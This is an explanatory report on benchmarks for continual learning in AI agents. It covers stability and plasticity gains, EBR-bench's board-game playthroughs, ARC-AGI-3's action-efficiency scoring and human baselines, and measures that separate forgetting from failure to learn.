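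Another agent made the opposite mistake in the survival task. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the fifteenth dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. The agent had already read earlier studies that covered such variables. In its reasoning, it dismissed the 28 groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and assigned each one the study's average survival. It scored 0.005, while an agent with perfect knowledge of the disease would score about 0.162 per dataset. In the database task, agents often kept a wrong early belief even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

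Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to separate such failures. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system has only older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, after some feedback under the new conditions. The two add up to the total gain. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. ACE and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Two systems with the same total gain could therefore behave very differently when a firm changes its software.

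### Why unrelated tasks hide the difference

Asawa and colleagues give each set of problems a hidden common structure. Shu and colleagues instead control how individual tasks relate to each other. AgentCL's tasks cover coding, research that requires gathering evidence, and language reasoning. Its scores measure the gains from transfer between tasks.

Memory designs that differed on AgentCL's planned streams looked much alike on its naive ones, partly because the naive streams don't guarantee any reuse of earlier work. Suppose a good memory raises the success rate by 30 points on any task that allows reuse, and a poor one raises it by 10. The two designs finish 20 points apart if every task allows reuse, but only 2 points apart if one task in ten does. With a gap that small, a few lucky answers can reverse the order, and the tester might conclude that memory design hardly matters.

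Shu and colleagues also built a memory system called MemProbe to find out which design choices matter. It stores raw interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and it filters out unreliable experiences before adding the rest to its long-term store. The planned streams showed differences in plasticity more clearly than the naive ones. They tested generalisation on held-out tasks from outside the stream. Gains on these tasks and on the naive streams were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that a good design needs stability as well as plasticity, so that the agent can reuse experience without being misled by it.

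A planned stream is a sensitive test because it guarantees that good memory has a chance to help. It doesn't show how much memory would help in ordinary work, where the share of tasks that can reuse earlier ones may be much lower. The naive streams are therefore a useful check, even though they are poor at ranking designs.

### Ten playthroughs of a board game

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at. The part the benchmark covers takes a person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

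Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current rules. An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the score, out of 21 objectives, comes from the better of the last two. The agent has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map, but it must discover the objectives for itself. It can take notes, which are its only way to keep specific details when the harness compacts its history.

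The first results, in July 2026, were negative. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play up to 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert human's score of 20 objectives. The newer models beat their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

Two weaknesses kept the scores down. The first was poor management of fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and gets about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 points and got 7.7 rounds. They often pursued objectives without first dealing with whatever was causing the fatigue.

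The second was a lack of experimentation. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic deck types, and agents could use most of their playthroughs to try them. Yet each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its exploratory playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many types as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2.

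Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, and a later guide with step-by-step instructions added more. So the agents could make some use of good advice, but they weren't producing it for themselves.

### From no gain to five objectives

A flat curve suggests that practice isn't helping, but it doesn't measure how much practice helps. In late July, Epoch AI added a control run in which the agent gets only two playthroughs and is told at the start to score as well as it can immediately. The learning score is the better of the last two scores in the longer run minus the better of the two scores in the control run. Using two attempts from each run keeps the longer run from benefiting from more chances at a lucky score. The control agent can still take notes and learn from its first playthrough,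 so the difference measures what the extra playthroughs add, not the whole effect of experience.

Learning scores were close to zero or negative at first. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, nearly a quarter of those available, and other leading models had gained between 2 and 3. Epoch AI found that the more capable models took better notes. It also agrees with an outside audit that its set-up probably understates how much models could learn.

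Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July finding therefore no longer holds for the strongest models. Their improvement also weakens the explanation Epoch AI favoured at the time, that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training data covers. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar games, but that would most directly raise their first scores, not how much they improve with practice.

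The comparison with humans is based on a study that Epoch AI ran from mid-July to mid-August 2026. The 15 participants came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and had varying experience of the game. They played on a private website, with nearly the same information as the agents, for up to 60 hours at $30 an hour. A score of at least 10 objectives raised their pay by 25%, and at least 15 raised it by 50%. Two people dropped out early, leaving 13 in the published results. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

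### The card that skipped the game

A high score on EBR-bench can also come from a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. The best human player had also used the card, while earlier models had played it without making full use of it.

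In September 2026, Epoch AI banned the card from the default test. It accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate, but wanted to measure a broad ability to learn the game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". In tests on several other leading models, the ban had no significant effect on scores, which suggests that the older results are still comparable.

The ban is open to dispute, because a good learner might find an overlooked card after a few playthroughs. But Astra's perfect scores don't show that it found the trick through practice. A model that noticed the card's power while reading the rules would do equally well in the two-playthrough control, and its learning gain would be close to zero. The test also can't register any improvement beyond 21 out of 21, so banning the card restores some room for scores to improve.

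### Weak starts, unequal controls and quick learners

A system can show a large gain because it does badly without experience. In the survival task of Asawa and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems, 0.795, but also the lowest score, −0.784. A negative score means that its predictions were worse than giving every group the study's average. The gain was large because the control run had scored about −1.58. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement doesn't solve this, because the system still ranks first. It gained about 16% of what was available, compared with about 14% for the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, which finished well above zero.

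The database task has a milder version of the problem. Runs without memory often dropped to zero on a question, while runs with memory stayed at a modest level. Experience usefully prevented failures, but a reader who saw only the gain might think the agent was steadily improving. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward beside gain. Reward is measured against the same reference for every system, so a developer can't raise it by building a system that performs badly without its notes.

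The human comparison on EBR-bench has another problem, which is that gains are calculated differently for people and AI models. For a model, Epoch AI compares a ten-playthrough run with a separate two-playthrough run, in which the model tries to score well from the start. Epoch AI can't erase a person's memory, so for people it compares the best of their last two playthroughs with the best of their first two. The players knew that the first two wouldn't count. If they used those playthroughs to explore, their starting scores were too low, which made their gains too high.

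Epoch AI replies that the game is hard enough for first scores to be low regardless, and that its review of the transcripts found nobody sacrificing the early playthroughs. Any remaining bias of this kind would make people look like better learners than they are, so the gap between them and the newest models may be smaller than it appears. Other features of the study could make people look like worse learners, because participants who already knew the game had less left to learn and those who stopped early had fewer chances to practise. A fairer comparison would need a second group of people who play only twice and know that both attempts count. Differences between the groups would add noise, but each gain would then have the same kind of control.

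A strong first attempt causes the opposite problem, because it leaves little room for gain. A system that goes from 95% to 97% has the same normalised gain, 40%, as one that goes from 40% to 64%, but the first system's two-point rise may be luck. Asawa and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing tasks on which every system starts low. As models improve, though, testers have to keep finding new tasks or making the old ones harder.

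Low starting scores don't account for learning within a single task. Suppose one agent works out the database's naming rules in two queries, while another needs ten and then remembers them for the remaining questions. The second agent has far more to gain from its memory, because the first can rediscover the rules in two queries each time and so already has a high control score. Subtracting that score removes the effect of the first agent's quick learning along with the effect of its prior knowledge, so the faster learner can end up with the smaller gain.

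## The case for scoring efficiency on levels that build on each other

Subtracting a control run's score hides whatever a system learns quickly within a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, scores systems without this subtraction. It gives a system a game the system has never seen, without instructions, and counts the actions it takes to finish each level, so a system that learns faster scores higher.

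The Foundation bases this approach on Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* page defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By this standard, finishing a game matters less than how much experience the player needed to finish it.

### Counting actions

Learning can take data, time and computation, and it can be risky, as when a robot damages itself while practising. *ARC-AGI-3* replaces all of these with one measure, the number of actions. A system that quickly forms a correct idea of the game will take far fewer actions than one that blindly tries everything. Testers can also count a person's actions the same way as a machine's.

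Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour between two clicks without lowering its score. The score therefore reflects how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation it uses to interpret that experience. The Foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which covers a month-long trial of the first games, divides a player's actions into exploration, which reveals the rules, and execution, which applies them. The score counts both. In a competition held during the trial, completion and efficiency ranked two agents in opposite order. Explore It Till You Solve It, which built a map of the game's states as it searched, finished 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64% on an early version of the measure. Fluxonian, which used a language model, finished only 5 levels but took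 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. The searching agent would suit someone who just wants the games finished, but the ARC Prize Foundation would not prefer it, because an agent can finish a level through a large enough search without understanding it.

### Why later levels should need the earlier ones

The Foundation's designers aim to make later levels hard by requiring players to combine what they have learned, not by making the rules more obscure. In remarks published by Fast Company Middle East, Chollet called this a small amount of continual learning.

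Counting actions suits levels that build on each other because the people who set the standard for level four have just played levels one to three. Suppose they finish level four in 20 actions. An agent that remembers the earlier rules might also need 20, while one that has forgotten a rule might spend 15 more actions finding it again. Those extra actions lower its score on level four even though it finishes, so the tester can detect the loss without sending it back to an old level. This only works if level four needs the earlier rule, which designers aim for but may not achieve in a particular game.

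### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On every turn, the agent receives the current grid, or a series of grids if something on the screen is moving. It replies with one action, and nothing changes while it thinks. Depending on the environment, it may have up to five keys, an undo action, and the ability to click on any cell.

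A short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. The prompt doesn't explain the rules or what winning involves. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same prompt, and both people and models knew which actions were available. Neither group knew it was taking an ARC Prize test.

The player therefore has to find out what the actions do, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The games rely on some basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, and conventions such as green meaning "go". Because a name could give away the goal, they also keep the games' informal names private and identify each game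 publicly by a four-character code.

The opening level is a tutorial, easy enough that an agent pressing buttons at random will occasionally finish it. For the first level of a game called ls20, the Foundation calculated the probability of a random win as 1 in 355. Later levels must not be winnable by luck, so the Foundation's software plays them at random for up to a million steps to check that it doesn't complete any of them.

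Each environment has at least six levels and several mechanics, or rules for how things in the game behave. The Foundation considers it a design mistake for a game to repeat one mechanic on bigger and bigger boards. It also checks that the environments differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

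The test has 135 environments. The 25 public ones show what the test is like, and the Foundation keeps the other 110 private. It uses 55 of the private ones to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The private environments are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than if the two sets were alike.

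### Seven levels of vc33

In the public environment vc33, the player changes the volumes of several objects until they reach heights marked on the screen. The player does this by clicking on parts of the picture, with no character to move, and has to discover which parts respond. Ten people tried it in the Foundation's tests. This table shows how many completed each level and the level's share of the total score, which grows with the level number.

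| Level | Players who completed it | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 9 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 7 | 17.9% |
| 6 | 7 | 21.4% |
| 7 | 6 | 25.0% |

Level 1 takes fewer than five actions, about enough to discover that clicking in the right place changes something. One of the ten players never got past it. StochasticGoose, the agent that won the 2025 competition, made nearly 350 clicks without any result at the start before it learned which parts of the picture responded.

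Everyone who passed level 1 also finished level 2, but one person got stuck on level 3 and another on level 4. The seven who passed level 4 all completed levels 5 and 6, although level 6 takes about 50 actions, ten times as many as level 1. One of the seven failed on the final level. Most of the people who gave up did so early, which suggests that working out the rules was harder than using them on a longer puzzle, but with only ten players the evidence is weak.

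Another public environment, tu93, shows more clearly how rules accumulate. It is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing it in a harness that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze. It then wrote one for the combat rules and another to predict where the patrols would go, and it compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. An agent that had to relearn the maze when the patrols appeared would have had much more to work out at once.

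### From actions to a score

The Foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level the agent finishes, the tester divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The environment score is an average in which each level counts in proportion to its number:

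environment score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers.

This score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. An agent that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The final RHAE is the plain average of these scores over all environments.

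In the following invented example, the agent matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × level number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

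The last column adds up to 7, so the agent scores 7/15, or 46.7%. With equal weights it would have scored 65%.

The Foundation gives early levels little weight because they are easy and an agent may pass them by luck. Giving later levels more weight also rewards a system that starts slowly but learns. If the agent in the example had taken twice the human number of actions on level 1 instead of level 4, it would have scored 61.7%. Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating the total score. If the Foundation compared total actions instead, five wasted moves on level 6 of vc33 would matter as much as doubling the number of actions on level 1.

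Levels are weighted by position, which isn't always a good guide to difficulty. In cd82, a public game with six levels, two of the eleven testers couldn't get past level 2, while most of those who did went on to finish the game. Level 2 carries less than a tenth of the weight, but an agent that gets stuck there also loses the credit for the four levels after it, so an early failure can lower the score by far more than that level's weight.

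### A maximum of 115% or 132%

*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the maximum level score. The text gives 115%, but the printed formula caps the ratio of human to agent actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current rules in ARC Prize's documentation match the text.

The higher limit lets an agent make up for a worse result on one level. Suppose it gets the maximum score on the first four levels of a five-level game. With a limit of 115%, it can take about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. With a limit of 132%, it could take about 68% more.

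### Who sets the human standard

The Foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a firm limit of 30. Some people rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood how the payments worked, and the Foundation excluded them.

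Ten people tried each environment. If fewer than two of them finished every level on their own, the designers revised or dropped the environment. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count.

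The standard was higher at launch, when the Foundation used the second-best player on each level as the baseline and allowed no credit above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, three weeks after the launch. ARC Prize gives two reasons for it. First, an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the minimum number of actions impossible to reach, so the second-best player's result depended partly on luck. Second, someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%, because nothing could offset the weak level. The Foundation put the net effect of the change at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

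The baseline is the median among players who finished a level. On the last level of vc33, it comes from fourth place among six finishers and ignores the four players who didn't complete it. Only two of twelve players completed the last level of sp80, and the baseline comes from the slower of them. The old rule, which used the second-best player, gives the same baseline. In five of the 25 public environments, including sp80, only two or three players finished the final level, so the median finisher is also the second-best. The April change therefore made no difference on some of the levels with the most weight.

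### Below 1%

The Foundation launched the full test on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sums up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April, six days after the scoring change, lists these results on the 55 environments for commercial models:

| Model | Score at release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
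| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

These scores are so low that even a tutorial level would make a noticeable difference. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches people on the first level and fails the second scores 4.8%. If all the games had six levels, a model could average about 0.5% by doing this in one game in ten, or by finishing every tutorial with three times as many actions as a human. The total doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but in both the model has shown almost no ability to build on what it learned.

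The gap closed quickly. By September, ARC Prize was reporting 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness.

The 100% figure for humans means that people can solve every environment, since at least two people solved each one. It doesn't mean that a typical person gets a perfect score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned at launch that the figures for people and machines are not on the same scale.

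The Foundation's later release of human data shows how much this matters. It records 342 attempts at the 25 public games, step by step. The results add up to 145 complete solutions, or 42% of attempts. All ten testers solved r11l, but only two of fourteen solved bp35. Unfinished levels alone limit the human average. Even with perfect efficiency on every level they completed, the ten players of vc33 would have averaged about 71%, and the ten players of ft09, another public game, about 46%. Those averages are still about a hundred times the best model's score at launch. The headline comparison therefore exaggerated what an ordinary person could do, but people were far ahead of the models on either scale.

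### Is the test rigged against machines?

Some critics think the scoring made this gap look larger than it was. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 calls the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning the Foundation chose its methods to get the result it wanted. momom2 argues that the rules guarantee a high human score, penalize performance below human level and hide performance above it, so the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human.

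The human result is partly guaranteed, because the Foundation says it discarded or revised the games that people couldn't solve. The test is meant to find things that people can learn without training and machines can't, and a game that nobody can solve wouldn't help with that. Selecting games this way makes the solve rates less reliable, though. Some games probably passed because their ten testers happened to be good at them, and a new group might do worse.

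Describing the score as a comparison with the best human is too strong, especially now that the baseline is a median. The score also falls gradually as an agent takes more actions, so it isn't really yes-or-no. An agent that takes 1.2 times the human number of actions gets 69% for the level. The score drops to 44% at 1.5 times, 25% at twice, 11% at three times, and 1% at ten times the human number. It therefore distinguishes well between agents that are close to human efficiency, but poorly between those that are far from it.

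The Foundation squares the ratio because an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half credit, which the Foundation considers too generous. It took the idea for its formula from Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure that gives a robot less credit for taking a longer route to its destination. But that measure uses the plain ratio, so it is a precedent for scoring efficiency, not for squaring the ratio.

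Squaring also makes progress look more sudden than it is. An agent that improves from ten times the human number of actions to five times needs half as much experience, but its level score rises only from 1% to 4%. Halving the actions again, to 2.5 times, raises the score to 16%, and another halving, to 1.25 times, raises it to 64%. The proportional improvement is the same each time, yet a graph of the scores would look almost flat and then rise steeply. Anyone using RHAE to forecast progress should therefore look at the action counts as well.

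momom2 is right that the test can't measure much beyond human level. An agent needs only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline to reach the maximum for a level, so one that needs half as many gets no further credit. The Foundation's concern is that an agent might find an unintended shortcut. If people need 20 actions and a machine finds a way to finish in two, an unlimited score for that level could outweigh everything else in the environment. Epoch AI faced a similar problem when GPT-6 Astra exploited a single card in its board game, and banned the card. Capping the score is a milder remedy, because the agent may still use the shortcut but can't gain much from it.

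### Stopping after five times the human count

On its official leaderboard, the Foundation ends an attempt when the agent has used five times the human baseline for a level. Running a leading model through the whole test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and much of that could be spent on aimless clicking. The Foundation argues that the cutoff hardly affects the results. At five times the baseline, a level is worth 4%, so an agent that continued would gain less than that.

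This is true of the level where the agent stops. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that can't finish one never reaches the next. An agent might play level 1 of a five-level game as well as a person, then need six times as many actions as a person on level 2 because it is slow to discover a rule. If it understood the game from then on and played the last three levels at human efficiency, it would score 87% without the cutoff. With the cutoff, it would never reach those levels and would score 6.7%.

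Such an agent is plausible. The Foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but ARC Prize's September analysis reported that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics. When a system searches for a long time and then plays efficiently, the cutoff can remove most of its score. The cutoff probably made little difference to the comparison with people in March, when the scores were so low. It could matter more for a model that understands most games but takes a while to get started.

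A tester could reduce the problem by giving each agent one action budget for the whole environment. The Foundation prefers to judge each level separately, because an agent with actions left over from an easy level might waste them on a harder one. The tester could avoid this by using the overall budget only to decide when to stop the agent, while still counting actions level by level for the score, but this would make the test more expensive.

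### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow kind of learning. Its games behave in fixed ways and have definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and open-ended innovation, but it did not say which would be in its next test.

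Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The test will concern what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger, who are outside researchers, also associate ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation.

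Neither the Foundation's September remarks nor Faisal's report includes any plan for longer sequences, a curriculum or a further test of continual learning. A tester could ask for an invention on a standalone problem, so ARC-AGI-4 may or may not have levels that build on each other.

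## Can a test tell forgetting from failure to learn?

An ARC-AGI-3 score shows how far an agent got in a game and how efficiently it played, but not why it stopped. The agent may have forgotten an earlier rule, failed to learn the newest one, or learned both but failed to combine them. A developer would fix each problem differently.

### Three agents stuck on level 4

In an invented game with five levels, the player pushes blocks to an exit. Level 2 teaches that water dissolves red blocks. Level 4 introduces a painted tile that turns any block blue, and the only solution is to push a red block over the tile and then across a pool.

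Three agents finish levels 1 to 3 as efficiently as people do and then get stuck. One has forgotten what water does to red blocks and keeps losing them in the pool without working out why. Another remembers the water but never discovers what the tile does. The third knows both rules but doesn't see that it has to paint the block before crossing the pool.

RHAE weights each level by its number, so all three agents score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this weighting as a reward for agents that carry early rules into later levels. The weighting penalises all three agents equally for failing to do this.

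A tester can tell them apart with three short extra tests, or probes: a replay of level 2, a new level with the painted tile but no water, and a replay of level 4 with all the rules written out.

| What went wrong | Replay of level 2 | Level with only the tile | Level 4 with all rules written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the water rule | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never learned the tile rule | Passes | Fails | Passes |
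| Can't combine the rules | Passes | Passes | Fails |

An agent that has forgotten the water rule may rediscover it during the replay by losing a block or two, so the tester should count actions as well as passes. The replay should also use a new layout, because an agent that saved its winning moves could pass the old one without knowing the rule.

Even a failed replay doesn't prove forgetting, because an agent can pass a level without having understood it. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed an agent through the public games by reading the scripts and notes it wrote. An early version of the agent cleared level 1 of the game wa30 on the theory that the game contained pushable boxes, then failed level 2 because it relied on the same theory. To rule this out, a tester can set a new version of a level as soon as the agent passes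 the original. If the agent passes the new version but fails a similar one later, it has probably forgotten something.

An agent can also fail because it remembers a rule that no longer holds. In the game m0r0, a horizontal control reverses direction on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs that used the model Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. In one of them, it corrected the direction there, carried the correction into level 6, and was wrong again. That run still cleared all 183 public levels and scored 99.95%, so a nearly perfect score doesn't rule out this kind of mistake.

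ARC-AGI-3 has none of the three probes. Its agents never return to a level they have cleared, so backward transfer is undefined, as Wu and colleagues point out.

*EmbodiedCLBench* comes closer to testing whether an agent can combine what it knows, because it gives the agent two basic tasks before each advanced one. An agent that passes both basic tasks and then fails the advanced one probably hasn't had time to forget much. But it may have failed because the advanced task is twice as long, rather than because it has trouble combining skills. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time will complete two actions correctly 81% of the time, but four actions only 66% of the time.

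### A falling curve without forgetting

The same arithmetic affects any test in which an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing every level it reaches. It finishes level 1 in 90% of its runs, level 4 in 66% and level 8 in 43%. The agent is as good at level 8 as at level 1 and has forgotten nothing, but a graph of these rates makes it look as if it gets worse as it goes along.

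A more useful figure is the pass rate among the runs that reached a level, which stays at 90% in this example. *Continual Learning Exam*, with its 120 five-level ladders of office work, allows the same calculation on real results. These are the figures for its best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, with one chance to revise:

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
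|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The number of ladders still going falls from 103 to 28, but the pass rate is slightly higher on level 5 than on level 2. Across all 17 systems, the median pass rate among ladders that reached a given level rises from 55% on level 2 to 80% on level 5.

That rise doesn't prove the systems were learning. Suppose half the ladders are so easy that an agent always passes every level, and on the other half it has a 50% chance of passing each level. Among the ladders that reach each level, it passes 75% at level 1, 83% at level 2, and 90% at level 3. The rate rises without any improvement in the agent because hard ladders drop out, leaving a larger share of easy ones. *Continual Learning Exam* includes the same warning about its own figures. This effect could also hide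 real forgetting if the mix of remaining ladders gets easier as fast as the agent loses skills.

Later levels may also be harder in themselves. A submission in *Continual Learning Exam* must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items on level 1 to 37 on level 5. An agent with an independent 98% chance of satisfying each item would pass a 19-item list 68% of the time and a 37-item list 47% of the time.

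Some systems passed the early levels of a ladder but failed later ones. For example, Qwen3.8-Max, running in the OpenClaw harness, passed level 4 on only 2 of the 13 ladders where it had passed level 3. The system may have forgotten something it had learned, or level 4 may have required something it had never been able to do.

### Levels the agent never reached

When each level unlocks the next, the score counts levels the agent never tried as failures. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 286 of the 600 levels, so 314 count as failures. It tried and failed only 92 of these, one at the end of each unfinished ladder, and never saw the other 222. The share of levels it could pass is therefore between 47.7%, if it would have failed all 222, and 84.7%, if it would have passed them all.

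The true figure is probably well below that upper limit, since ladders where the agent failed early are likely to be difficult throughout. Still, the score combines 92 levels that the agent failed with 222 that it was never tested on.

*Continual Learning Exam* allows a run to start partway up a ladder, so a tester could start each unfinished ladder at the level after the one the agent failed, to see how much ability the locking rule hides. This wouldn't fully recreate a normal run, because the agent would have the earlier files without the experience of making them. If it started at level 4 and failed, it might lack something it would have learned from level 3.

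### Why a forgetting score needs a learning score

A perfect forgetting score may only mean that a system never learned anything. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) raises a milder version of this problem, in which one system forgets less than another but learned the tasks much less well in the first place. A system that drops from 90% to 70% forgets more than one that drops from 50% to 45%, but most people would prefer the system that finishes at 70%.

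A test can also make the opposite error and report forgetting when nothing was learned. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) considers a program that guesses at random on an image test with five tasks of two classes each. Its accuracy on the first task falls from 50%, when it chooses between two classes, to 10% after the fifth task, when it chooses among ten. The usual formula reports this as 40 points of forgetting, but accuracy fell only because there were more answers to choose from.

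Real networks can show the same pattern. A network that trains on the digits 0 and 1, and later on 2 and 3, may still tell 0 from 1 but confuse 0 with 2. It hasn't necessarily forgotten anything, because it never had to tell 0 from 2 during training. The very low class-incremental scores that van de Ven and Tolias reported may therefore reflect some failure to learn as well as forgetting.

A fairer account uses two numbers, which *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) defines for tests on sensor data:

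- Forgetting = the system's best earlier accuracy on a task − its accuracy on that task now.
- Intransigence, or failure to learn = the accuracy of a reference model − the system's accuracy just after training on the task.

The reference model here is one that trains on that task alone. If a system is at its best just after training, the two numbers add up to its whole shortfall. In this invented example, two systems end with the same score for opposite reasons:

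| System | Reference model | Just after training | At the end | Failure to learn | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but forgetful | 90% | 88% | 60% | 2 points | 28 points |
| Slow but steady | 90% | 62% | 60% | 28 points | 2 points |

Earlier work by Chaudhry and colleagues used a reference model with access to the data from every task at once. *Knowing when we do not know* rejects this as too strong an assumption for a system that sees its tasks one at a time, and uses the single-task model instead.

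Harmon and colleagues counted gains and losses separately, but neither version does. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also criticises the usual measures for mixing the two.

### Knowledge that is still there

All these measures count knowledge as lost when a system can no longer show it. But a language model sometimes still has that knowledge, just as a person can blank on a familiar name without having forgotten it.

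Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people so that they could control what a model knew. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later recovered only to about 20%.

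To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at many points, retrained each on half the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't reveal the test answers, so a model that had lost those facts should have failed. But the copies scored nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and still scored 96% at the end. The comparison is conservative, because the whole answer had to be right in the retest, while the earlier scores depended only on its first word or part of a word.

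Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept the facts but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. They call this spurious forgetting. If they are right, protecting the parts of the model that handle this alignment should help. Freezing the model's lower layers did raise accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best other method they compared reached 22%. But 44% is still far below 96%, so freezing kept only part of the knowledge accessible.

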